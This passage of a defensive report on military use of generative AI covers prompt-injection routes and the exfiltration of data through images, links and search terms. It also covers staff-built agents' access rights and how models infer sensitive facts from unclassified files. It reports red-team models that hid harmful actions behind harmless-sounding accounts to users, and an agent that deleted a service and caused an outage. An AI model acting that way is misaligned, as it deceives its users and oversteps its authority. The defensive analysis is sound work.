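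David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He compares it with SQL injection, an older flaw that let attackers type commands in SQL, a database language, into an ordinary web form and have the database carry them out. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and filters, special markers and extra training are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks.

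David C compares the model to a deputy whom an outsider can always talk into misusing the boss's authority. Designers can limit what the model is allowed to do, but they can't make it impossible to trick. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI acknowledged in the same month, December 2025, that the problem may never be fully solved.

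The falling attack success rates weaken part of this argument, because a model may not need a perfect boundary if it recognizes hostile text almost every time. People also resist most fraud without one. But an attacker can find the rare text that gets through and use it repeatedly, whereas ordinary users encounter failures at random. The adaptive tests of 2025 also broke defenses that had looked almost perfect. Better models reduce successful attacks, but not yet by enough to justify giving a model unlimited access to sensitive files.

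System design offers a stronger defense because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. In one arrangement, a model plans the steps from the user's request alone and never sees outside text. A second model reads the outside document but can't send email or open files, and it returns only the item the plan calls for, such as the delivery date in a supplier's bid. Ordinary software checks each step against fixed rules. A hostile bid can still make the second model return a false date, but it can't add a step that sends the unit's budget to the bidder.

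David C recommends this kind of design, and Dziemian and colleagues also call for defenses outside the model. Disagreement remains about what such a design leaves exposed. It can contain theft and unauthorized actions, but it can't guarantee that an answer about a hostile document is accurate, because some model still has to read the document. This limit matters when the user wants a letter translated or a bid summarized, since the answer's content is what they need.

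### Keeping outside text apart

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside bidder can't open the contracting office's files, so a model reading the bid shouldn't be able to either.

Staff can follow this rule on a portal without new software. They open a new conversation for outside material, turn off connections to mail, shared files and the web, and upload only the document in question. But many useful tasks, such as comparing a bid with the office's own price estimate, combine inside and outside information. For these, a person can copy the few necessary figures across. If an agent does the work, its builder can apply the same rule by limiting what the agent can reach.

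Marking the outside text is easy and makes crude attacks harder, but the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that it isn't enough on its own. Natanzi and Tang list two other defenses, approved sources and labels that record where each retrieved passage came from. A label helps most if the software enforces it, for example by refusing to send email while text from an outside source is in the conversation, because the model may not act on a label that appears only in its prompt.

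### Closing the ways out

If a model must handle both outside text and private data, the remaining protection against theft is to block every route by which the data could leave. The best-known routes are images in answers and links, which can send data out when the user clicks on them. The model can also put data in web search terms, emails, calendar invitations or files in shared folders.

An accredited data center doesn't close these routes by itself, because the images load in the user's browser, which is outside the data center. An officer can ask the portal's managers whether answers can load images or open links from outside, whether any approved site will fetch other addresses, and whether the software removes dangerous content before the browser displays it. Varonis stressed the last point after SearchLeak. Data loss prevention software may miss such a theft. Noma's researchers warn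 that it was not designed to detect an AI assistant sending data out, and a request for an image looks like ordinary web traffic.

Blocking outside images affects users little, since most staff work needs only text. Blocking web search is a bigger problem, because staff may go back to private chatbots to get it. A unit could offer search in a separate conversation that has no access to the unit's files.

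### Asking a person before acting

The software can also stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. Natanzi and Tang include human approval among the defenses for models that use tools. Approval suits actions that people recognize, such as sending an email to an outside address or deleting a file. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, GeminiJack or SearchLeak, because browsers don't ask before loading an image.

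Before approving an action, the user has to see the action itself, with the real recipient and the real attachment. The model's description is not enough, because contestants in Gray Swan's event got models to cause harm and then give the user a harmless-sounding account. Most agents keep a record of their steps, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The software should ask for approval only when an action sends something out or can't be undone, because a clerk who approves 60 harmless steps a day will probably approve a harmful one too.

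Someone other than the user should watch the logs. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an attack right, so a model's failed attempts to use a tool may be the first sign of one. Users can notice some signs, such as an assistant searching the mailbox when nobody asked it to. But if they close the window without reporting it, the security officer never learns which document caused it, and that document may still be in the shared folder when the next person asks a question.

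## Setting limits on agents that staff build

An agent can show files to the wrong people without any attack, because of the way it was set up, and any GenAI.mil user can set one up. Google added Agent Designer to the portal's version of Gemini on 10 March 2026. Staff describe a task in plain English and get a working agent without programming. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, suggested using it to draft meeting papers and award submissions. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can take in various data sources, and staff can share them with their teams for immediate use. Staff have also been able to build such assistants as custom GPTs in ChatGPT Mil since August.

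### What staff have built

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected users to build a handful of agents. They built more than 40,000 in the first week and more than half a million by late 2026, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google sponsored that page, but the figure is consistent with the official counts from earlier in the year.

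Many of these agents probably get little use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 sessions per agent. A session is one person using one agent once. Staff were then running about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. If a few popular agents had thousands of sessions each, most of the others were barely used.

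Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyze financial data. A few units had expert help, with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force placing specialists inside the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps to put agents into their daily work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

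Most builders have had less help than that. DefenseScoop reported that 50,000 people had signed up for GenAI.mil training by June, or about one for every 30 users. On 21 July, an Air Force captain from Stanley's office taught sailors at US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii how to build agents, as a photograph published with Tucker's article shows. Two days later, a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma drew so many people that latecomers had to stand.

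Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* reports that instructors at Tinker showed staff how to base an agent on a single authoritative document, such as the dress and appearance rules, and told them to check its answers. Such an agent is a good place to start because everyone may already read the rules, so sharing it exposes nothing. Highland mentions no lesson on access rights, which matter once an agent reads material that not everyone may see. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes agents that query both uploaded documents and live datasets on the War Data Platform, a department-wide data service.

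Builders are also short of time. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said that the department had lost good people to staff cuts while the war with Iran added work, and that staff were "pressurized to use" the tool. Builders in that position are likely to pick whichever setting makes the agent work.

### Whose access rights the agent uses

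When an agent opens a file for someone, it can use either that person's access rights or its builder's. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a commercial tool for building agents, offers both options. Microsoft warns in its instructions for administrators that if builders store their own sign-in details in an agent, every user can get information that only the builder's account is allowed to read.

Suppose a builder can read 12,000 files, and each of 200 colleagues can read 3,000 of them. If the agent uses the builder's rights, each colleague gains access to the rest:

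12,000 − 3,000 = 9,000 files

If the agent uses the rights of whoever is asking, colleagues gain access to no new files. If it uses rights that cover 9,000 files they couldn't otherwise open, they don't see a list of those files, but any of them can supply part of an answer. Sharing the agent with 20 people instead of 200 reduces the number of people who gain access, but each of them still gains access to all 9,000 files.

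The builder may choose the riskier setting for an innocent reason. Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft help forum about an agent meant to give colleagues data from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests. Duffy had read access and wanted the agent to use it on everyone's behalf. A coworker knew which setting to change. Nothing suggests that this data was sensitive, but a sergeant could do the same with personnel files.

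By default, agents made in Copilot Studio run with the access rights of the person using them, and Copilot Studio warns builders who change this setting before they publish, according to Microsoft's description of its security scan. A warning may not stop a builder who has already decided that colleagues need the data. A stronger safeguard, which Microsoft (2026) listed as in development in July 2026, would prevent builders from sharing agents that rely on the builder's own sign-in details.

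Google's rules are different. According to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, anyone who receives a shared agent in the commercial version of Gemini can ask about the files its builder uploaded, even without permission to open them, while connected systems still apply each user's own permissions. Google Cloud's *Share an agent* warns more broadly that sharing an agent shares access to all its data sources. In the example above, a builder who uploads 40 files and connects nothing else would expose at most 40 to each colleague, far fewer than 9,000, but a single medical record among them would be enough to cause harm.

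Data connected to an agent can also leak if nobody sets up the permissions. In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a user of Google's forum reported that a test account could read a whole table through Gemini, although it could not open the table directly. The user then found that Google's instructions called for an extra column in the table to control access. This is one person's report about the commercial product, and GenAI.mil may work differently. A builder can check by having a colleague ask the agent about a harmless file that only the builder can open.

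### Folders that were badly shared all along

An agent that runs with the asker's permissions can still reach everything the asker can open, including files that someone shared too widely years ago. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. The usual causes are sites open to the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed.

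These files used to be hard to find. In the example, a curious colleague would need 50 hours to read all 3,000 files at one minute each, while an agent with a search index can find the relevant one in seconds. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems had relied on this effort to deter people, but that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He said he had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He did not say how many, and his company sells monitoring for agents.

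In a military unit, a folder shared too widely might hold a list of soldiers facing discipline or a draft of next year's moves. The unit can look for such files by searching from a newly arrived clerk's account for words such as "investigation", "medical" and "do not share". It should do this before connecting a shared drive to an agent, because afterwards any user can unintentionally run the same search through the agent.

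### Labels that the software ignored

Organizations also use sensitivity labels to keep certain documents away from an AI assistant. In early 2026, a fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarize emails labeled confidential, although the organizations had set rules to prevent this.

Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February, according to the technology news site The Stack. It found a coding error and began to deploy a fix within three hours. A week later, it said the problem had begun on 21 January, and on 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach the last customers. The fault affected emails in users' own drafts and sent folders. A notice about the fault appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England, and the service said no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

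Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The first claim is plausible, because the emails belonged to the people who asked about them. The second is harder to accept, because Copilot processed emails that the customers' rules were meant to keep out of it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had designed Copilot to exclude protected content.

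The difference matters to a unit that uses labels to mark material an AI service isn't authorized to hold, because processing that material is itself a spill. A unit can test its labels by putting an invented, labeled email in each folder and asking the assistant to summarize it. Microsoft logged this fault 13 days after the date it later gave for the fault's start. A weekly test that included the drafts and sent folders would probably have revealed it sooner.

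### Agents that outlive a posting

Service members commonly change posts every few years, and an agent can keep running after its builder leaves. In a list of ten common mistakes with agents, Microsoft (2026) warns that colleagues can still use a published agent that everyone has forgotten. If the agent runs with the builder's permissions, it may also keep access that nobody in the office would approve today.

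Microsoft's search for ownerless agents checks whether the builder's account is disabled. It would find agents left by a civilian who resigned, but could miss those left by a captain who moved to another base and kept an active account. The unit would do better to compare its list of agents with its current staff roster.

An old agent can also give outdated answers. One suggestion at the Tinker workshop was an agent based on the recently updated fitness standards. After the next update, an agent with the old file would still answer confidently and cite a genuine document, and an airman could train for the wrong test. Staff may not need their own agent for simple policy questions. In June, the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, to GenAI.mil.

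### What organizations can see

There is little evidence on how well organizations can see what their agents do. Microsoft describes a support worker who connects a help desk agent to an internal database and lets anyone use it without signing in. Microsoft says security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates an agent like this, but it gives no figures and sells software meant to find them. No public survey or audit seems to have measured how many agents organizations fail to notice, or how many agents on GenAI.mil run with their builder's access rights.

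The Pentagon can count its agents and sessions, but these totals don't show which files an agent opened. An official told Breaking Defense that the agents' IL5 authorization showed they met rigorous security controls, but each builder decides what an agent reads and who may use it. In September, Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping their workflows, according to Harper, which suggests that the existing map is incomplete.

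To get its own evidence, a unit can have its security officer pick 30 agents at random from the administrator's list and check whether each has an owner who still works there. If six of them do not, the share of ownerless agents on the whole list is probably between 8% and 39%. Even the low end would justify a cleanup. For the same 30 agents, the officer can also check whose rights each one uses and when someone last ran it.

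### Approving an agent

Half a million agents among 1.7 million users comes to about 300 for every 1,000 users. If one review takes 20 minutes, a unit with 1,000 users would spend about 100 hours reviewing its existing agents. A reviewer may manage that once, but builders would have to wait for a review of every new agent, and some would go back to private chatbots. Pentagon leaders also want speed. Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, told a conference that he was on "team 'Go Fast'".

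A reasonable compromise is to let staff build agents freely for their own use but require approval when an agent has other users, reads a shared drive or live data, or can change or send anything. Google's commercial version lets an administrator approve or deny requests to share an agent, and a security officer should ask whether GenAI.mil has this step turned on. The approval can fit on one page that records the agent's owner, data, actions, rights, log and expiry date.

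The builder is the easiest choice of owner because they know how the agent works and can fix it the same day, but they will leave the unit. The unit can instead assign the agent to a post, such as deputy logistics officer, and add it to the handover checklist, though the next person in the post may sign for an agent they don't understand. For a shared agent, it makes sense to name both the post and the person who can currently repair it.

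Unless someone has recently checked a shared drive's permissions, it is better to give an agent a short list of files than the whole drive. Access to the whole drive gives the agent the best chance of answering an unexpected question, and the builder never has to update a list. But it also includes every folder with the wrong permissions, and the agent may reveal something sensitive by combining harmless files. A short list is easy to review, though the agent may miss a relevant document without the user noticing.

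An agent that can send emails or update records saves more work than one that only drafts them. It can also do more damage, even if nothing it reads contains a hidden instruction. Breaking Defense reported that an Amazon agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage after deciding that the best way to upgrade a service was to delete it and start again. The agent didn't need a person's permission. A unit should limit an agent to drafts at first, and let it take an action later if staff have approved nearly every draft unchanged and someone can reverse the result.

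The strict option is for an agent to use the access rights of the person asking. Two colleagues may then get different answers to the same question because they can open different files, and neither may realize that an answer is incomplete. Agents that run on a schedule also fail, because no user is present to sign in. Microsoft lets administrators forbid agents from using their builders' rights, but this immediately changes every existing agent in the affected area. That control is off by default and was due for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a notice reproduced by the IT company itelio. For a nightly report, the unit could create a separate account that can open only the folder the report needs. This takes more work than letting the agent use the builder's rights, but it limits a mistake to one folder.

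A log that counts only sessions is easy to keep and reveals nothing private, but it won't help an investigator who needs to know what a colleague saw. A full log of questions, opened files and answers would help, but it is itself sensitive, and staff who feel watched may avoid the tool. If the agent uses the builder's rights, the file server may record the builder as the reader of every file, so the agent's own log has to record who asked. It is usually enough to record the user, the time and the files opened, and to keep full text only for agents that handle personal data.

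A useful agent with no expiry date keeps working without anyone having to remember it. An expiry date forces someone to decide whether the agent is still needed, but the agent might stop in the middle of an exercise. The system can warn the owner two weeks before the date, and an administrator can then withdraw the agent from other users before deleting it. Microsoft recommends a similar period of limited availability for unused agents.

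The page might look like this for two agents:

| | Fitness rules, for a whole base | Vehicle readiness, for one logistics section |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Fitness program manager | Deputy logistics officer, with a named sergeant for repairs |
| Data | The current standards, one file | One folder with recently checked permissions |
| Actions | Answers questions | Answers questions and drafts reports, which a person sends |
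| Rights | Everyone may read the file | Those of the person asking |
| Log | Number of sessions | User, time and files opened |
| Expiry | When the standards change, or after one year | After 90 days, or when the owner leaves |

The fitness agent needs only a quick look, while the readiness agent needs the full 20 minutes. If its builder later connects a second folder, the approval should lapse until someone checks that folder.

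## Judging when combined unclassified information becomes sensitive

A readiness agent with the right owner, the right permissions and a carefully checked folder can still write a sentence that belongs on a classified network. Suppose a clerk asks why the fuel budget is running out early. The agent reads the leave calendar, the fuel orders and a list of hotel bookings, all unclassified, and answers that the battalion seems to be moving to a port in the second week of March. This can happen without anyone leaking a document or hiding an instruction in one.

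### Compilation and inference

Under section 1.7(e) of President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, officials may classify a compilation, meaning a collection of individually unclassified items, if together the items reveal "an additional association or relationship" (Information Security Oversight Office, *Executive Order 13526*, 2009). That association or relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

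A compilation of unclassified information becomes classified only if an official with classification authority decides to classify it and can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The subject must also fall into one of the categories in the executive order on classification, which include military plans and the vulnerabilities of installations. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified. A clerk using a language model has no say in this decision, but may be the only person who sees the sentence that combines the information.

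Inference means deducing a protected fact, usually with less than complete certainty, from facts that one is allowed to see. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s study of databases by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes this from compilation, which concerns how officials should treat a collection of information.

Ashby and colleagues' stock example of a compilation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the whole book is classified. They ask what the agency wants to protect with this rule, which could be the size of each office, the total number of staff, or the names of people with special skills. Without an answer, nobody can tell how many pages together become sensitive.

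A single telephone number can be enough to reveal what an office does. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes an office whose cover story gives its specialty as "Language". Someone released the office's real telephone number, which did not directly break the classification guideline. A database user without clearance could then use the number to find the office's likely employees, look up their specialties, and work out what the office did. A rule against releasing the whole telephone book would not have prevented this, because only one number was released.

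A chatbot can pool the items and state the conclusion in one reply. It also brings a great deal of common knowledge and knowledge of the field to every file it reads, so it does not fit the assumption many database researchers made, that the person drawing the inference knows only what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues pointed out that real adversaries use both kinds of knowledge too.

### The Strava map

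The best-known military case involved a fitness app, not a language model. In November 2017 Strava published a world map with bright lines where its users ran and cycled. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map showed military bases. Bright lines in a city meant only that many people exercised there, but few local people in the deserts of Syria and Afghanistan used the app, so a bright loop there was probably foreign soldiers jogging around their base.

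Strava's map combined runs that soldiers had chosen to upload, and each run was harmless on its own. Many of the bases were already visible on satellite images, but the map also showed which places people occupied and which paths they used. It had been public for about two months before someone with the right background knowledge examined it closely and publicly pointed out what it revealed. In August 2018 the Pentagon prohibited staff from using location features on phones, watches and fitness trackers in operational areas.

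### Where language models combine information

The clerk's question is an example of pooling files. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) tells Marines that they can upload PDF, Word and text files to GenAI.mil and get answers drawn from them. It also lists a planned connection to the Corps' own data sources. The user is normally allowed to read every file, but the answer is a new, unmarked document on a system that is not allowed to hold Secret information. If the agent searches a folder that has been shared too widely, the pool also includes files that nobody meant to put in it.

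A model can also combine public sources, and a foreign analyst who asks it will get much the same answer as a soldier. Once the facts are public, the unit can't stop anyone from combining them, so it can only control what it publishes next, as the Pentagon did after the Strava map.

A unit's stored prompts are a third collection, though few people think of them that way. Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, argues in *An Emerging Risk* that pooled prompts form a "cognitive fingerprint" of how American officers think. He imagines a student who asks a language model for an essay on how China would respond to an exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The prompt reveals the topic, and the follow-up questions reveal how the student reasons about it.

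Johnson thinks Gemini for Government protects the data better than public services but also gathers far more of it in one place. His article is an opinion piece and describes no theft of military prompts. It relies partly on models repeating users' private inputs, for which there is little evidence. His argument doesn't depend on this, because an intruder with an administrator's account could read the stored chats.

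If 50 planning staff each sent 20 prompts a day, they would produce 20,000 in 20 working days. A person would need about 83 hours to read them at 15 seconds each, but a language model could sort them by topic and date far faster. The prompts may also be franker than official papers. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites research in which users often disclosed more to conversational software than to humans or questionnaires.

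*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) describes a 1978 court case in which someone asked for the titles of National Security Council memoranda issued since January 1969. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles. Its staff secretary said that the full set of titles would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely worried the United States and how its government reacted to events. The court agreed, apparently in part because the list gave the titles in order, but it left room for a later request for the titles in scrambled order.

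A chat history records what a staff was concerned about and when. If someone needs old prompts for training or statistics, the unit can make them less revealing by removing dates and names and shuffling the order.

### The promised classification guide

At a Pentagon data conference in February 2024, an audience member asked Captain Lugo, Task Force Lima's commander, about models that combine unclassified data into something classified. People had already asked him about it perhaps five times that day. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, Lugo couldn't officially say whether it was a problem yet, but he could "theorize pretty confidently" about it, since people had combined unclassified data this way before generative AI. He thought the models' speed and the amount of information they could reach were new.

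Lugo gave the example of someone who combines operational details to work out where a particular unit will be and when. He also worried about maintenance manuals. But because the material is so mixed, he didn't know whether people could trust what a model produced, or tell if it was classified or even real.

Lugo said his team was writing a classification guide for language models and that he had to finish it before he could claim "mission complete". His team was also supporting a group that was drafting guidelines for the whole government. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024) reported that in October 2024 Pentagon spokespeople did not directly answer questions about the task force's final report and other required products. The Washington Times (2024) reported that on 11 December the department said the task force was ending and published a summary of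 its work.

The summary does not mention a finished guide. In it, the CDAO requested research on aggregation, with help from the department's information and intelligence offices, but that research was still to be done. A non-public guide may exist, but users can't count on finding it. The Marine Corps (2024) issued its own guidance that month. It holds users responsible for what they enter and tells them to follow existing classification and operational security rules, but gives them no test for when combined information becomes sensitive.

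Older classification guides are still useful. Agencies with classification authority must write guides for the people who apply markings, and a senior official must approve each one in writing. A weapons program's guide may already list combinations that are classified, so a user who works on that program should check it first.

### How well models infer hidden facts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models posts by real Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their first three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. They needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did. Anonymizing the text did not prevent these inferences. For instance, a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in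 Melbourne, where drivers at many junctions turn right from the left lane.

Since then, researchers have let models search for the clues themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer, searches the web, and uses what it finds to write the next searches. They tried it on 30 computer scientists who had consented. The agent can combine separate sources, for example to identify an anonymous poster from a censored screenshot of an acceptance email, a remark about food near campus and a public list of accepted papers.

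| Who did the profiling | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Ordinary chatbots without web access got almost nothing right, so the agents succeeded because they could retrieve information, not because the models had memorized it. Chen and colleagues chose to profile researchers because researchers have unusually full public records, and a supply sergeant with few public traces would probably be harder to profile. The totals also include facts that a web page states outright.

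Companies' secrets have proved much harder to infer. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) invented 16 companies, wrote a public record for each, and asked 128 questions about their private affairs, such as how many months of cash they had left. He compared four language models and two versions of his own software. On 56 of the questions, none of the six gave a correct answer for any company.

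Many correct answers were also only good guesses. Al Ameen's own software got 512 right, but 465 of these were the most common answer to that question, usually "no" (for example, to whether an acquisition was pending). When the language models supported an answer with a quotation, the answer was right 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Two of the models were small enough to run on a home computer, and adding one more system had cut the number of unanswered questions from 61 to 56. Stronger models might therefore recover more.

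A military question such as "Will this battalion deploy next month?" is a weak test of whether combined files are sensitive, because someone who always answers "no" will usually be right without reading them. A model's answer reveals something only if the files move it away from what anyone would have guessed without them.

### What three clues add up to

Suppose there are 1,000 battalions like the clerk's and 100 of them will deploy next month. Before anyone looks at the files, the chance for any one battalion is 10%. A gap in the leave calendar appears in 80% of the battalions that will deploy and 20% of those that won't, so it is four times likelier if the battalion is going:

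100 × 0.8 = 80 deploying battalions with a gap
900 × 0.2 = 180 other battalions with a gap
80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

A battalion with a leave gap is still more likely to stay than to go. Now suppose that a large fuel order and a block of hotel rooms are equally strong clues, and that all three are independent of each other. With two of the clues, the chance is 64%. With all three it is:

100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 deploying battalions with all three
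900 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 7.2 other battalions with all three
51.2 / (51.2 + 7.2) ≈ 88%

The executive order gives no percentage at which a compilation "reveals" something. Some researchers cited by Ashby and colleagues say a probabilistic channel exists when the likelihood of a forbidden inference exceeds an acceptable limit, but someone has to choose that limit. Most planners would probably be unconcerned by a likelihood of 31% and worried by one of 88%.

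The result of 88% depends on the clues being independent, which real clues rarely are. A large exercise also stops leave, uses fuel and fills hotels. If about 60 of the battalions that stay are on such an exercise and show all three signs, instead of the 7 that would show them by chance, the calculation becomes:

51.2 / (51.2 + 60) ≈ 46%

In the extreme case, all three files repeat one email from the operations office, so they count as a single clue and the chance is 31%. Al Ameen's software groups copies of the same announcement and counts them as one source. A chatbot won't reliably do this, and may present three copies of a rumor as three confirmations.

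If the fuel order and hotel rooms are present but the leave calendar is normal, the chance of deployment falls back to 31%, because 80% of battalions that stay have a normal calendar, compared with only 20% of those that deploy. A user who uploads the fuel and hotel files but forgets the calendar gets an answer that is too confident.

Clues can also reveal more together than the calculation suggests. A roster might list each platoon's destination by a code letter, while another file explains the letters. Neither file alone changes the 10%, but together they reveal where each platoon is going. This is the clearest case for section 1.7(e), because only the combination reveals the association.

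### How strong the argument is

The case for special care with combined information is that harmless items can add up to a protected fact, models make combining them much easier, the results are right often enough to use, and an adversary can get the items or the answer.

Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, disputed part of the claim that harmless items can add up to a protected fact. He argued that if the combined information is classified, at least one piece of it must be too, because otherwise an adversary could collect and assemble the pieces. He also reasoned that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing any number of them does none either.

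The deployment example shows that the arithmetic is wrong because damage depends on what a reader can conclude, and three clues that are weak alone can make a strong case together. But Quist's practical point holds, since stamping "Secret" on the clerk's summary does little if the enemy can see the leave calendar, the fuel orders and the hotel bookings. Protecting the hotel bookings would leave the enemy's estimate at 64%, and protecting the fuel orders as well would lower it to 31%.

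The Army did much the same in a case that Quist describes. A reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units, at a time when the regulation treated a single unit's rating as unclassified. Right after first refusing the request, the Army changed the regulation to make each unit's rating Confidential. A district court ordered the ratings released, since people could ask for them one at a time. In 1982, an appeals court reversed this, accepting generals' statements that the whole list would show the Army's combat potential.

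There is strong evidence that language models make it cheaper to combine unclassified information. Staab and colleagues measured this in 2023, and Chen and colleagues put the cost of a profile at under $3.

The evidence on whether the results are accurate enough is mixed. Models do well on people with long public records and poorly on the private affairs of invented companies. No public experiment seems to have tested them on a real or simulated military unit's files.

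An enemy can read public sources freely, but needs a stolen account, a breach or a disloyal insider to get a unit's pooled files or prompts. There is no public evidence that an enemy has obtained such material from GenAI.mil. The argument that combined unclassified information can become sensitive is therefore strongest for what a unit publishes. For material inside the portal, it is a reason to limit how much one stolen account can open.

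### Objections and replies

Search engines have let patient people combine unclassified information for decades. Ruser read the Strava map by eye, and the human experts in the test by Chen and colleagues made no mistakes. A state with plenty of trained analysts may therefore gain little from chatbots. A small militia or a criminal group gains more, because profiling a unit of 1,000 people with a chatbot would cost less than $3,000, while experts would need about 300 hours. Unlike search engines, chatbots can also have access to the unit's leave calendar, and they write conclusions that are saved in a chat history.

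The answers may be wrong, as Lugo warned, but an enemy doesn't need certainty to act on them. A 64% chance that a battalion is heading for a port is enough reason to watch the port. Errors also create extra work for the defending side. A clerk can't tell whether the sentence about the port is a lucky guess, and if an operations officer says when the model is wrong, the officer's silence will reveal when it is right.

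The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that any rule broad enough to catch every dangerous combination would stop ordinary work. A folder of 200 files contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three, too many for anyone to review. In September 2023 the Space Force paused its staff's use of web-based chatbots on government computers "due to data aggregation risks", according to iTnews Asia's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. The pause blocked all the harmless questions on those computers along with the risky ones.

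Software can't easily do the checking either. A blog post from Canisius, a university in New York, describes a test in which ChatGPT was given two invented articles about imaginary creatures and drew a conclusion that neither contained. The post argues that no one can list every such conclusion in advance and decide its classification. It considers having a model on a Top Secret network check the answers of one on a Secret network, but if the checker reported that an answer was Top Secret, the Secret network would then hold Top Secret information. A checker above GenAI.mil would have a similar problem, because the user would learn from a refusal that the guess was right.

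A workable rule can start from the few facts that need protection instead of the thousands of items that might reveal them. Ashby and colleagues make the same point about databases, and note that some researchers consider it unsound to base limits purely on the number of records. The Pentagon's response to Strava was fairly narrow in this way, restricting one kind of data in the places where it could get people killed.

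### A test before pooling files

Units already keep lists of facts that they want to hide from an enemy, which operations security officers call critical information lists. Someone who is about to upload several files can use that list, along with the classification guide for any program involved, and work through five questions:

1. Do the files touch any fact on the list? If not, go ahead.
2. Could the answer state one of those facts more firmly than any single file does? Combinations of who, where, when and what is broken deserve the most suspicion.
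3. How many separate clues are there, once copies of the same message count as one?
4. Can the task be done with fewer files, or with vaguer ones?
5. Who else can read the answer and the saved chat?

The user should not ask the chatbot whether the combination is sensitive, because the model may write out the conclusion the user is trying to avoid. A colleague from operations can judge it from a list of file names.

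Answering the fourth question often solves the problem. Al Ameen tested a defense that replaces a revealing phrase with a true but vaguer one, such as changing "Board of directors" to "its senior governance". When a fact appeared in only one place, the vaguer phrase hid it from all four language models and took 40% less editing than deletion. A fact that appears in two files needs changing in both.

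These invented cases show how the test might turn out:

| Files and task | What the answer could reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published fitness and dress rules, to answer questions | Nothing on the list | Go ahead |
| A year of gym bookings, to plan opening hours | A sudden drop when a unit leaves | Use averages for each weekday |
| Leave, fuel and hotel records, to explain a budget | When and where the battalion is going | Use only fuel totals for each quarter |
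| Readiness reports from every company, for a one-page summary | What the brigade can't do at present | Ask the security officer, and probably use the Secret network |

In the last case, vaguer wording won't help, because the brigade commander needs to know exactly what is missing, and those same details would make the summary useful to an enemy.

If an answer states a protected fact, the user should not forward it or repeat it in an unclassified email. The executive order requires people without classification authority to protect any information they produce that they believe should be classified, and to send it promptly to the agency with authority over the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

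## Preparing to lose or distrust a model supplier

A unit that relies on one company's model can lose it when that company drops off the approved list. The model can also change while its name stays the same, and someone can compromise it, or the software and people that connect it to its users. Staff notice a missing model within minutes, but they may need weeks to notice a changed one and may never notice a compromise.

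The best-documented loss of a supplier came in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

### The dispute over use limits

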